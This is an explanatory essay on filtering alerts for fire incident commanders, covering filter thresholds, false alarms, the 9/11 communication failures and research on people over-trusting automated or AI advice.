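A separate rule keeps vital items, such as known enemy positions and bombs, visible. The software first marks every object "to be determined", then changes the vital ones to "show". The location filter can hide only the remaining objects, so users can widen or narrow their focus at any time without losing the vital items.

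In the apartment fire, suppose a crew leader on the fifth-floor landing has an awareness range of 10 metres, and a gas cylinder is 11 metres away in a third-floor flat. The cylinder itself is out of range. But if it could do damage up to 5 metres away, its impact zone reaches the fourth floor, which is part of the evacuation group's operation zone, and overlaps the crew leader's range, because 11 is less than 10 + 5. The display therefore shows the cylinder, which a filter based only on distance would have hidden.

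Spheres model smoke poorly because smoke climbs open stairwells and stops at closed doors. The working version of the filter ignored buildings and terrain when it calculated impact zones, because military information specialists had warned the designers not to count on an accurate model of the area. Fire crews often lack an accurate floor plan too. In the flat in Texas, walls, doors and a low hallway ceiling strongly influenced where the heat went.

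Livingston and colleagues report that the filter worked well in their tests, and their before-and-after pictures show a much clearer view. In their user experiment, 14 members of their laboratory's staff compared ways of drawing objects hidden behind buildings, which did not test the filter. A more important measurement than the clarity of the view would be how often users missed something because the filter had hidden it.

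### AUDREY

AUDREY, the Assistant for Understanding Data through Reasoning, Extraction, and sYnthesis, was a much more ambitious attempt to filter by role. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and the US Department of Homeland Security developed it together. JPL's *A.I. Could Be a Firefighter's 'Guardian Angel'* (2016) describes the plan. Sensors in firefighters' clothing and elsewhere would report positions, heat in other rooms, and dangerous gases. Cloud software would combine these with other data, such as satellite images, and send alerts to each responder's phone or head-mounted display, including only what was relevant to their role. It would also recommend how the team could work together and predict which resources it would need next.

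When JPL published this account in August 2016, the version of AUDREY for first responders had been in development for nine months. That June, the developers had demonstrated it at a public safety meeting in San Diego. They fed it data from various sensors, and it sent safety recommendations to a mobile device. The demonstration was virtual, and JPL gives no figures for accuracy, missed hazards or speed. Edward Chow, the programme manager, said that field demonstrations should follow within a year. The Department of Homeland Security had already given AUDREY an award, but it was for collaboration between the two organisations and is not evidence of how well the system performs.

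Chow argued that systems with fixed if-then rules struggle when some of the information is missing, and that AUDREY's "complex reasoning" would cope better. This is a reasonable argument, since half the sensors in a burning building may not be reporting. But a crew leader can learn a fixed rule and predict when it will fail. If the software selects information differently each time, a crew leader who sees no warning about the next room cannot easily tell whether the room is safe, the room has no sensor, or the software filtered out the reading as irrelevant.

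Chow also said that firefighters "won't run into the next room where the floor will collapse". That depends on a sensor detecting the weak floor and a signal reaching the cloud and returning through the building. JPL's description resolves neither problem. A convincing trial would send crews through a training building with known hazards, count how many warnings reached the right person in time and how many went to the wrong person, and compare the results with those of an experienced aide using a radio for the same task.

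### Role-specific equipment in use

Equipment that firefighters already carry filters information by role in simpler ways. The three burned firefighters in Texas wore air packs that had a display inside the mask and also transmitted cylinder pressure to a terminal in the command vehicle. Such displays normally show wearers their own air supply. The terminal covers the whole team, and a technician who travels with the chief operates it. Both roles therefore get the pressure data in a form that suits them, without anyone using the radio. The air packs could also record breathing rates, but the department did not use that function.

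NIOSH writes that the terminal "bridges communication gaps" through audio and visual alerts, captures radio transmissions, and identifies firefighters in distress. This describes the product's purpose, much as a vendor would, but the NIOSH report doesn't test these claims. At this fire, the log shows all three firefighters in alert on the terminal at 05:42, three minutes after the radio Mayday and about when another crew confirmed that everyone was out. It is unclear from the log whether the alert was late or was only recorded late.

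Neither air pressure nor a distress alarm would show that a hose was empty. A rule that alerted the commander when a crew had made the same request twice without a reply might have helped. The terminal already captured radio traffic, so the necessary data may have been available. The rule would still fail if two people had talked over each other, or if the software had misheard "charge the line".

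American wildfire crews use a shared map and mostly choose for themselves what to look at on it. This works best for someone planning the next shift or driving to the fire. A crew crawling through a flat cannot browse a map, so the designers of equipment for interior crews have to select more of the information in advance, and their guess about what the crew needs matters more.

### Who receives what at the apartment fire

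The table applies these methods to three roles at the invented apartment fire. The interior crew is one of the four Division 4 crews working on the fourth floor.

| Item and method | Incident commander | Division 4 supervisor | Interior crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp temperature rise at a fourth-floor window (threshold and location) | One line: fire may be entering the fourth floor, Division 4 knows | At once, with the window's position and the time of the reading | By voice from the supervisor: where the heat is, and whether to stay |
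| Woman in 5C cannot reach the stairs (role) | One line: rescue on the fifth floor, evacuation group on its way | A warning that the evacuation group will need the fourth-floor landing | Nothing, unless the supervisor wants them to protect the landing |
| Firefighter low on air (threshold) | Only if the crew fails to come out | Notice that the crew is leaving and its position needs cover | An alarm to the wearer and the crew leader, before anyone else |
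| Second unanswered call for water (next decision) | An alert that names the crew without water | At once, so that someone can go to the engine | Confirmation that water is coming, or an order to back out |
| Five-minute update (AI summary, which an aide checks) | Crew positions, unmet needs and unanswered questions | The part about Division 4 and the stairs | Nothing |
| Available but not sent (on request) | Drone images, call recordings, every crew's air supply | Drone view of the fourth floor, positions of neighbouring crews | Own air supply on the mask display, anything else by asking the supervisor |

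The interior crew receives the least information, mostly by voice, because they wear masks and gloves and can barely see. Their equipment also filters information. The Texas department's coats had about 20% more area with four or more layers than a standard three-layer coat. Extra insulation protects firefighters, but it can also keep them from feeling a room get hotter. NIOSH lists this among the contributing factors, though it says only that insulation has the potential to dull perception. A heat warning may therefore be more useful to a well-protected crew than to a lightly dressed one.

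Whether the temperature warning should go straight to the crew is open to argument. Sending it through the supervisor gives the crew one clear instruction from someone who knows where the other crews are, but it takes time. The search crew in Texas went from good visibility to smoke down to the floor, apparently in well under two minutes. One compromise is to copy the soldiers' filter and send a very short list of messages, such as an order to get out, directly to everyone affected. The list has to stay short, or the crew will again have to sort messages in the smoke.

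The last row of the commander's column contains nearly everything. The commander can open those items but doesn't know what is in them. If the filter wrongly identifies the woman in 5C and the caller in 5E as the same person, the recording that would correct the mistake is one tap away, but the commander has no particular reason to open it.

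## Setting the filter: false alarms, missed warnings and hidden information

A filter that selects messages for a commander can pass an unimportant message, which takes up some of the commander's attention, or withhold an important one. Changing the filter's threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, and only better data or better software can reduce both. A fire service that buys a filter is therefore also choosing how many important messages it will accept missing, even if the vendor set the threshold and nobody at the service has asked what it is.

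### Where the threshold belongs

In signal detection terms, the filter is a detector, critical items are signals, and routine items are noise. The filter scores each item on its evidence, such as a rise in temperature. The most useful score is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that evidence is among critical items than among routine ones. If 30% of critical drone readings show a rise of 50 °C in a minute and 1% of routine ones do, a reading with that rise has a likelihood ratio of 30.

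Let p be the share of all items that are critical, and q the probability that one particular item is critical, given its evidence. Withholding the item has an expected cost of q × (cost of a miss). Passing it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × (cost of a false alarm). Passing is therefore cheaper when:

q / (1 − q) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, q / (1 − q) equals the likelihood ratio multiplied by p / (1 − p). Substituting this gives the rule for the filter, which should pass an item when:

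likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives a more general version that also counts the value of correct decisions. The filter should require more evidence the rarer critical items are, and less evidence the worse a miss is. In an emergency, critical items are rare and misses are very harmful, so the two factors strongly affect the evidence required, in opposite directions.

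The rule assumes that every item either matters or doesn't. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, point out that standard signal detection theory rests on this assumption. The reading from the hot fourth-floor window doesn't fit it well, because it matters a great deal to Division 4, somewhat to the evacuation group, and hardly at all to a crew connecting a hydrant. Applying the rule separately to each role, with its own p and costs, partly solves this problem.

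### A lenient and a strict filter at the apartment fire

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that four of the 400 items an hour are critical for the commander, so p is 1% and (1 − p) / p is 99. A share this low is plausible. *Situational Awareness as the Imperative Capability for Disaster Resilience* (Pak and Mostafavi, 2025) cites a study of social media from a 2017 earthquake and wildfire in which only about 2% of tweets could improve responders' safety.

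The table compares two settings of the same filter. Both have a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.3, which is very good.

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 95% | 76% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Critical items passed an hour | 3.8 of 4 | 3.0 of 4 |
| Routine items passed an hour | 19.8 of 396 | 2.0 of 396 |
| Share of passed items that are critical | 16% | 61% |
| Likelihood ratio at the threshold | 1 | about 21.5 |
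| Cost of a miss that would justify the setting, in false alarms | 99 | about 5 |

The last two rows follow from the hit and false-alarm rates. If the scores form bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at the threshold is −½ [z(H)² − z(F)²]. For the strict setting, z(H) is 0.706 and z(F) is −2.576, so the logarithm is 3.07 and the ratio is about 21.5. The strict setting is optimal only if a miss is 99 / 21.5, or about 4.6, times as bad as a false alarm.

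A commander who tried both settings would probably prefer the strict one. It delivers five items an hour, most of them worth reading, while the lenient one delivers about 24, most of them not. But the strict filter removes about one critical item an hour, compared with one every five hours for the lenient filter, and the commander never sees the removed items. At five seconds per item, reading five false alarms takes 25 seconds, and it would be hard to defend missing the woman in 5C to save that time.

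If these two settings were the only options, the lenient one would be better whenever a miss was worse than about 23 false alarms. If a miss were as bad as 1,000 false alarms, even the lenient setting would be too strict. The rule would then pass about 72 items an hour, of which only one in 18 would be critical. Trying never to miss anything would therefore take up the commander's time, since reading each item for five seconds would take a tenth of the hour.

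Real alarms show the same trade-off. *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* tested software that uses wearable motion sensors to detect when someone gets out of bed. About 2% of the short stretches of data contained a bed exit. Raising the alarm threshold from 0.20 to 0.70 cut false alarms from 4.0 to 0.7 an hour, but the share of bed-exit data detected fell from 94% to 87%. A fire service should ask its vendor for false-alarm and detection rates at several thresholds, because a single accuracy figure would not show this trade-off.

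### What frequent false alarms do to the commander

A commander who is on the radio may miss an item that passes the filter, or may see it and not believe it. Suppose the commander acts on 80% of the items that arrive, whether or not they are critical. With the lenient filter, the chance that a critical item leads to action is 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%, the same as the share of critical items that the strict filter passes. With the strict filter, the chance of action falls to 0.76 × 0.80 = 61%.

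The weak assumption is that the commander acts on 80% of the items from either filter. People who receive many false alarms may start to ignore alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect and hospital staff usually call alarm fatigue. If a commander acts on 80% of the strict filter's items, they must act on at least 64% of the lenient filter's items for the lenient filter to catch more.

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) showed that when danger is rare, even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give warnings that are mostly wrong. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports that people in their experiment mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of the alarms were right, but slowly when only 25% were. It also reviews an experiment by Bliss and colleagues in which most participants matched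 their response rate to the alarm's record, answering roughly half of the alarms when half were right.

A commander who did that at the apartment fire would act on 16% of the lenient filter's items and 61% of the strict filter's. Together, the commander and the lenient filter would catch 15% of critical items (0.95 × 0.16), compared with 46% with the strict filter. Which filter performs better therefore depends on how the commander behaves.

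Matching the response rate to an alert's reliability is a poor strategy at a fire. If an alert has a 16% chance of being right, a commander should respond to it every time, provided that a miss does more harm than about five wasted responses. Commanders don't have to guess if they can check the alert. Manzey and colleagues ran four laboratory experiments with 256 participants, in which between 10% and 90% of alarms were right. When participants couldn't check an alarm and no more than half were right, most left a significant number unanswered. When they could check alarms against the underlying data, this happened much less, even if checking took more effort. However, fire commanders always have other tasks, and a heavier load of other tasks did change how participants responded.

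Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared 15 care providers using default alarm thresholds on patient monitors with 15 using thresholds adjusted to the patient. The second group heard fewer alarms and answered a larger share of them, but this doesn't show that they caught more emergencies. In one of the driving experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether or not these were fairly reliable. The same paper cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally with systems that had different false-alarm rates. Frequent false alarms can reduce responses, but no study here gives the false-alarm rate at which fire commanders would start ignoring warnings.

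Designers often choose low thresholds anyway, to avoid missing anything. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and attributes the large number of false alarms in safety work to it. The approach is only safe if people keep responding to the alarms. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) modelled the alarm and the person as one detection system. They found that the threshold at which the alarm works best alone is not the one at which the alarm and the person work best together, and that designers could gain a lot by choosing the threshold to suit the person's workload. Vendors therefore can't determine the right threshold for a filter by testing it without a commander.

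### Graded warnings

A single threshold reduces a wide range of probabilities to "pass" or "withhold". Graded warnings, also called likelihood alarms, keep more of that information by using several thresholds, such as red for a probable danger and yellow for a possible one. In a 1988 study by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, participants did a tracking task while watching four numbers for signs of a signal, and a display showed them how likely a signal was. The graded display could help people divide their attention between the tasks, and it didn't necessarily add to their load.

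Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), compared different numbers of stages. They had 44 students calculate chemical orders while an alarm checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. The students had five seconds to decide whether to repair a container and no way to check the alarm. All the systems flagged the same number of containers, 68, but divided them differently:

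| System | Alert | Share of alerts that were right | Alerts that participants acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain alarm | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| One level of warning | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Two levels of warning | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Graded warnings led to fewer wrong decisions, and two levels did better than one, but the gain came from fewer unnecessary repairs. Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference in misses, which would matter more at a fire. Judging by the response rates, participants repaired about 16, 18 and 20 of the 29 faulty containers that the three systems flagged. Any reduction in misses was therefore modest, and the groups were too small to confirm it.

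The students also had little reason to act on yellow warnings. An unnecessary repair and a missed fault each lost them two points, so their best policy was to ignore any warning with less than a 50% chance of being right. A fire service would want commanders to check such warnings. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, any warning with more than a 1% chance of being right is worth checking. An experiment that penalised misses much more heavily would be a better guide to how commanders would respond to yellow warnings.

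Wiczorek and colleagues suggest another explanation for the extra level's benefit. Participants may have treated yellow as "normal", which would turn the four-colour system back into a plain alarm with a stricter threshold. In Colcombe's experiments on an aircraft traffic display, more false alarms made people worse at tracking and at a memory task, and a graded alert did not remove that effect.

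In the apartment fire, a graded display would show the commander five red items an hour, which pass the strict threshold, and about 19 yellow items an hour, which pass only the lenient one. Of the red items, 61% would be critical, compared with 4% of the yellow items. A commander who ignored the yellow items, as the students mostly did, would miss as many critical items as with the strict filter. Sending the yellow items to someone with time to read them would make more sense.

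### The helicopter reports of 11 September 2001

Some messages never reach a filter's threshold. On 11 September 2001, two New York police helicopters set off for the World Trade Center four minutes after the first plane hit the North Tower. Fire chiefs in the lobby were trying to work out what was happening 80 or more floors above them. One later told the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry that reported in 2004, that they received none of the helicopters' reports. Another said that people watching television knew more than the chiefs did.

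The police pilots spoke on a police channel. The fire department's main communications van could receive that channel but was in a garage for repairs, and the backup van couldn't. Both departments' protocols called for fire personnel to fly in police helicopters during an attempted rooftop rescue, but none were on board that day. The Commission describes no decision to keep the pilots' reports from the fire chiefs. The communications setup and the absence of fire personnel on the helicopters meant the reports could not reach the chiefs directly, however important they were, so a better threshold for filtering reports would not have helped.

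At 9:51, a pilot warned that large pieces of the South Tower looked ready to fall. The tower collapsed at 9:59. At 10:04, the police aviation unit reported that the top 15 floors of the North Tower were glowing red and might collapse, and at 10:08 a pilot said he did not believe the tower would last much longer. The North Tower collapsed at 10:28 with firefighters still inside.

The missing reports did not necessarily cause those deaths, and the Commission warns that their effect "should not be overstated". No police helicopter crew predicted a collapse before the South Tower fell. The fire department also missed a vital message from its own people. The crew of a fire department boat reported the collapse at once on a department channel, but the command posts at the scene had been abandoned and nobody there received the message. Within a minute of the collapse, a chief who didn't know about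 it had ordered everyone out of the North Tower.

Some firefighters missed that order because their radios didn't pick it up, they were on another channel, or they had no radio. The main channel may also have been too crowded. Others heard the order but did not hurry. Most of the evacuation instructions did not mention that the South Tower had fallen, and several survivors believed that they and others would have left faster had they known. A police commander did tell his teams why they had to leave. One team, on the 31st floor, found the news so hard to believe that they asked him to repeat it, and then they left. People may therefore be less likely to act on a summary that keeps the instruction but drops the reason.

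The Commission recommended a field intelligence unit that would receive and combine information from every service, including emergency call operators. Such a unit would still be a filter, and passing messages through more people can distort them. At 9:37, a caller on the 106th floor of the South Tower said that a floor somewhere in the 90s was collapsing. Fifteen minutes later, police officers at the scene heard that the 106th floor was crumbling.

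### Whether a filter makes decisions

Decision support, by definition, leaves the decision to a person. A filter arguably breaks this condition when it withholds information. A commander can only overrule a decision they know about, and a withheld item leaves no trace on the screen, so the filter's choice to withhold it is final.

The argument holds for an individual item but is too strong as a general claim. A withheld item determines the outcome only if it would have changed what someone did and nobody learns the same thing another way. The evacuation group may find the woman in 5C by knocking on her door. The commander can walk round the building, question a supervisor or change the threshold. These are real forms of control, but none will uncover a particular missing item in time unless something makes the commander suspicious.

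Silence can make that less likely. In Meyer and Kuchar's model, someone using an aid should accept weaker evidence of their own when the aid gives an alert and require stronger evidence when it doesn't. In one of their examples, where the person and the aid are equally sensitive, silence makes the person's best threshold about one standard deviation stricter. This is rational if the filter is as good as the person thinks. But a commander who overestimates it will discount a wisp of smoke at a window because the screen shows nothing on that floor. The filter then affects how the commander interprets what they see, as well as which messages they get.

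The natural reply is that people have always filtered information. Supervisors leave things out of their reports without being accused of secretly taking command. The events of 2001 support this reply, since vital information did not reach those who needed it because of ordinary channels, vehicles and overloaded people. No commander has ever seen everything, so comparing software with one who does is unfair.

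The reply is weaker at scale, because one piece of software may make the same mistake for everybody, while different supervisors make different mistakes. Suppose an aide, a division supervisor and a crew leader each independently catch 76% of critical items. All three would miss the same item only 1.4% of the time (0.24³). If they all depend on one strict filter that also catches 76%, they would all miss the same item 24% of the time. Every fire service that bought the product may also use the same threshold at every incident.

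It is less clear whether omissions are easier to see when a supervisor or software does the filtering. A supervisor knows what they left out, can answer questions about it, and may reconsider when the fire changes. Software usually does none of this during an incident unless someone has designed it to, but it can keep a complete record of what it withheld and why, which no supervisor could do. The argument is therefore strongest against a filter that keeps no record and supplies everyone at once. The case for treating a filter as an ordinary aide depends on safeguards that let people find what it left out.

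### Safeguards for withheld information

One safeguard is a list of messages that the filter may never suppress, such as distress calls, evacuation orders and reports of trapped people. This protects warnings of rare dangers from a threshold that suits common ones. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated hospital alarms for nine symptoms and tried a single risk threshold of 41% for all of them to limit the total number of alarms. The system would then have produced none for anxiety or nausea, the symptoms that worsened least often. It would have missed useful warnings, because with a separate threshold of 22.9% for nausea, 28.5% of nausea alarms were correct, about three times the underlying rate.

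The list has to be narrow, because the commander will also receive the false alarms in every category on it. If the service exempted all emergency-call notes at the apartment fire, the commander could receive up to 30 more items an hour, which would more than double the lenient filter's output. The list also works only if the software recognises the message. If the software transcribes "Mayday" as another word, the message won't match any rule, which is a good reason to base the list on emergency buttons where possible.

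A searchable log of withheld items, with the score and time of each one, costs little to keep and is very useful to investigators. It helps a commander much less during a fire because it is available only on request. The display could prompt a search by showing how many items the filter has withheld for each floor. If the count for the fifth floor suddenly jumped to 15, the commander would at least know where to ask questions, though a trial would be needed to find out whether anyone looks at the number.

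An aide could check a sample of the withheld items during the incident. With the strict filter, about 395 items an hour go unread, and about one of them is critical. An aide who read 40 of these at random, which would take 200 seconds, would have about a one in ten chance of finding it. Reading the 19 highest-scoring items would take half as long and find it about four times in five, if the aide recognised it. Random checks are still necessary because an item with a transcription error may have a very low score. They also let a service estimate its miss rate over many incidents.

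The aide's skill may look unnecessary until the software fails. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models a person who checks alongside an automated checker. The precision of the combined check is the sum of three parts: background evidence, the person's skill multiplied by the number of inspection steps, and the automated checker's precision. With invented values of 1, 4 and 11 for these parts, an error of size 1 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the miss rate is about 1% with the skilled person and 3% without one. If the software stops contributing, the skilled person misses 28% of errors, and a person with no relevant skill misses 74%. A service that judged the aide's value only by fires where the software worked would see a difference of two percentage points and might cut the job. The figures also depend on the person and the software having independent evidence,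 so an aide who reads only the software's transcripts would add less than they suggest.

The remaining safeguard is to agree the threshold before the incident. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), a paper on alarms in business processes, describes a practical method. The designers state what each kind of error costs, try many thresholds on records of past cases, and keep the one with the lowest total cost. They don't use the records that trained the software, because testing it on cases it has already seen could make it look more accurate than it is. A fire service could test thresholds on past incidents in the same way, and its chief would have to state openly how many interruptions are acceptable to avoid one missed warning.

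*Removable Defects* (2026) notes, however, that a well-run system has few labelled catastrophes in its records, so the examples have to come from history, simulation or other people's failures. It also argues that designers have built a system wrongly if nobody can adjust its threshold when the stakes change, which conflicts with fixing one number in advance. Suppose the apartment fire worsens and the share of critical items rises from 1% to 5%, while a miss is still as bad as 99 false alarms. The threshold should then fall from 1 to about 0.19, and the filter should pass about 68 items an hour, up from 24, just when the commander has the least time to read them. A threshold of 1 would still be right if an interruption had become about five times as harmful, which is quite possible in the worst minutes of a fire. A service could agree on two or three settings beforehand, name the events that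 trigger a change, and make the aide responsible for switching settings.

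## Automation bias under time pressure

Even a good threshold only controls which information reaches the commander, not how the commander uses it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. It can lead to omission errors (failing to act because the system gave no prompt) and commission errors (acting on a wrong prompt).

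In the invented apartment fire, the commander could make either error by relying on the screen after hearing the crew leader correctly report by radio that the woman is in flat 5C. If the software drops the message and the commander, seeing nothing marked on the fifth floor, sends the evacuation group straight up to the sixth, that is an omission error. If the software instead marks her in 5E and the commander sends a crew there, that is a commission error.

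### Complacency, justified trust and confirmation bias

Complacency is checking an automated system too little because one assumes it is working, whereas automation bias concerns the decision. A planning chief who stops looking at the air-supply terminal because it has been right all night is complacent, even if nothing goes wrong. Complacency and automation bias overlap when the terminal freezes and the chief fails to notice that a firefighter is running out of air, because that failure is also an omission error.

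A commander can reasonably follow a warning that turns out to be wrong. Suppose the software warns that the fire will break through to the fourth floor, and such warnings were right 60% of the time in trials. With the invented scores used earlier for Division 4, staying has an expected loss of 0.6 × 100 = 60, and withdrawing has an expected loss of 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16. The commander withdraws the crews, but the fire stays below the fourth floor, so they lose ground unnecessarily. An experiment that counts every wrong prompt a person follows as a commission error would include this decision, even though the commander was justified in trusting the warning.

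Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, and it can occur without a machine. A commander who has decided that the fire is confined to the third floor may attribute the hot window to flames from below, discounting the drone's report even though it is correct. Researchers can distinguish confirmation bias from automation bias by recording people's judgements before they see the advice, because someone who abandons their own answer for the machine's is not confirming a prior belief.

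### The flight-simulator experiments

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues did much of the early work on automation bias, using simulated flight tasks. In an experiment published in 1999, participants with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse at monitoring than participants with no aid. They missed events that the aid did not flag and followed its wrong recommendations even when these contradicted their training and fully reliable instruments. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes the researchers' conclusion that automated cues seem to make people less likely to seek other information or to process all the information they have.

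*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that a later flight-simulation study found crews just as prone to automation bias as people working alone. One likely reason is that a partner who sees the same display has little to add, as with Wolbers's paired commanders.

### Looking without seeing

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems of attention. A busy person gives less attention to whatever the automation seems to be handling. This explains why the planning chief stops looking at the terminal, but attention can also fail while a person is looking at the evidence. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes earlier studies in which some people followed wrong advice after viewing all the information they needed to reject it, which researchers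 call "looking but not seeing".

A commander might therefore open the recording of the crew leader's message, expect to hear "5E" because the map shows 5E, and miss that the crew leader said something else. The software's log would show that the commander had checked the source, but not whether the commander had taken in the message.

People may also notice contrary evidence but give it too little weight. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports a study of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses in a remote patient-monitoring task. Participants each reviewed ten patients and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Depending on the experimental condition, they had no AI help, a predicted chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, notes marking the relevant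 data, or both the prediction and the notes. In every condition, they could see the patients' vital signs and laboratory results.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that more accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, while the most misleading ones worsened it by over 100%. Performance depended on how concerned participants were about the right patients, so these figures are not shares of patients misjudged. Accompanying notes made little difference, even when they marked data that did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said its effect overwhelmed everything else.

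Explanations have a mixed record elsewhere too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A vendor that adds a "why?" button to its warnings should therefore have to show that the button helps people reject more of the incorrect warnings. The Ohio State result is weaker evidence about experts because only 12 participants were licensed nurses.

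### How much harm wrong advice does

Lyell and colleagues measured both kinds of error against a condition with no aid. They had 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list included one dangerous medicine. Correct alerts flagged it, while the faulty version of the system missed it and flagged a safe medicine instead. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and told them to always check the alerts against a built-in drug reference.

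| Share of scenarios with each error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine (omission) | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Withheld the safe medicine (commission) | 7% | 5% | 64% |

The students missed far more dangers with a silent, faulty system than with no system, although the same drug reference was available both times. But correct alerts prevented more omissions than faulty ones caused. Adding the two rows gives about 57 errors per 100 scenarios without alerts, 14 with correct alerts and 142 with wrong ones. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the system reduces total errors when it is right in more than about two-thirds of scenarios:

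14r + 142(1 − r) < 57, so r > 0.66

Here r is the share of scenarios in which the system is right. The calculation assumes that people would respond in the same way however often the system had been right. It is also a poor guide to the break-even point for fire software, because these students missed half the dangers when working without the system. A tool can still be worth having even if it causes automation bias.

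Experience gives some protection against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

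Experience would probably protect commanders less from automation bias at a battery fire than at a house fire. A run of correct suggestions before a wrong one is realistic, because commanders could come to trust software over months of routine fires before it fails at an unusual one.

Language models can mislead even people trained to evaluate their output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

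The doctors given flawed advice scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those given error-free advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the rest may have had little exposure to the errors. The trial shows that flawed advice led to worse reasoning than error-free advice. But because it had no group without AI and no group without training, it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone or whether the training helped.

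Evidence from practice is scarcer. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings in which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, which is a better record than the laboratory studies might suggest, but 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

### Two threat-identification experiments

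Incident commanders often see something only briefly before someone contradicts them about it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) recreated this situation in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with an ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or ally. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. The robot's advice was random, but it told participants only that it was fallible.

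In the first experiment, 135 people got 72% of their initial answers right. In trials where the robot disagreed, they changed their identification 58% of the time and their accuracy fell to 54%. UC Merced's own account, *Study* (2024), reports that final choices fell from about 70% right to about 50%, but that drop applies only to the half of trials in which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people almost always kept their answers, so accuracy across all trials was probably about 63%.

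The participants were somewhat selective about when they followed the robot, but they still gave up too many right answers. The published figures imply that they gave up roughly 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. If they had changed answers without regard to whether they were right, their accuracy would have dropped to about 46%. They had also been less confident in the answers they changed than in those they kept, so they had some sense of when they were guessing.

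Whether participants were unreasonable to follow the robot depends on what they could have known. If two independent observers disagree about a yes-or-no question, the rational choice is to side with the more accurate one. Participants never learned whether any answer was right, so they could not discover that the robot was useless, and those who rated it as more intelligent followed it more often. The experiment is strong evidence that people give untested advice a lot of weight, but weaker evidence that they ignore signs of unreliability, because they saw almost none.

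Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used a similar task with a deadline to compare 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then usually gave advice, which was randomly right or wrong. Participants could then change their answer.

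In the easier rounds, where they could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to the AI's answer in about 8% of the trials where it was wrong, compared with 18% for the public. These figures are adjusted for differences such as age, sex and background in AI. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the gap but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The cadets also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is about what guessing would produce. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but the two groups may still have differed in how hard they tried.

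The cadets also responded to the adviser's supposed credentials. They changed their answers almost twice as often when the AI or analyst was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still being tested. In the experiment, these descriptions had no connection with whether the advice was right. Giving weight to such a claim is sensible if it is true, but fire services can rarely check similar claims from vendors.

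### What time pressure changes

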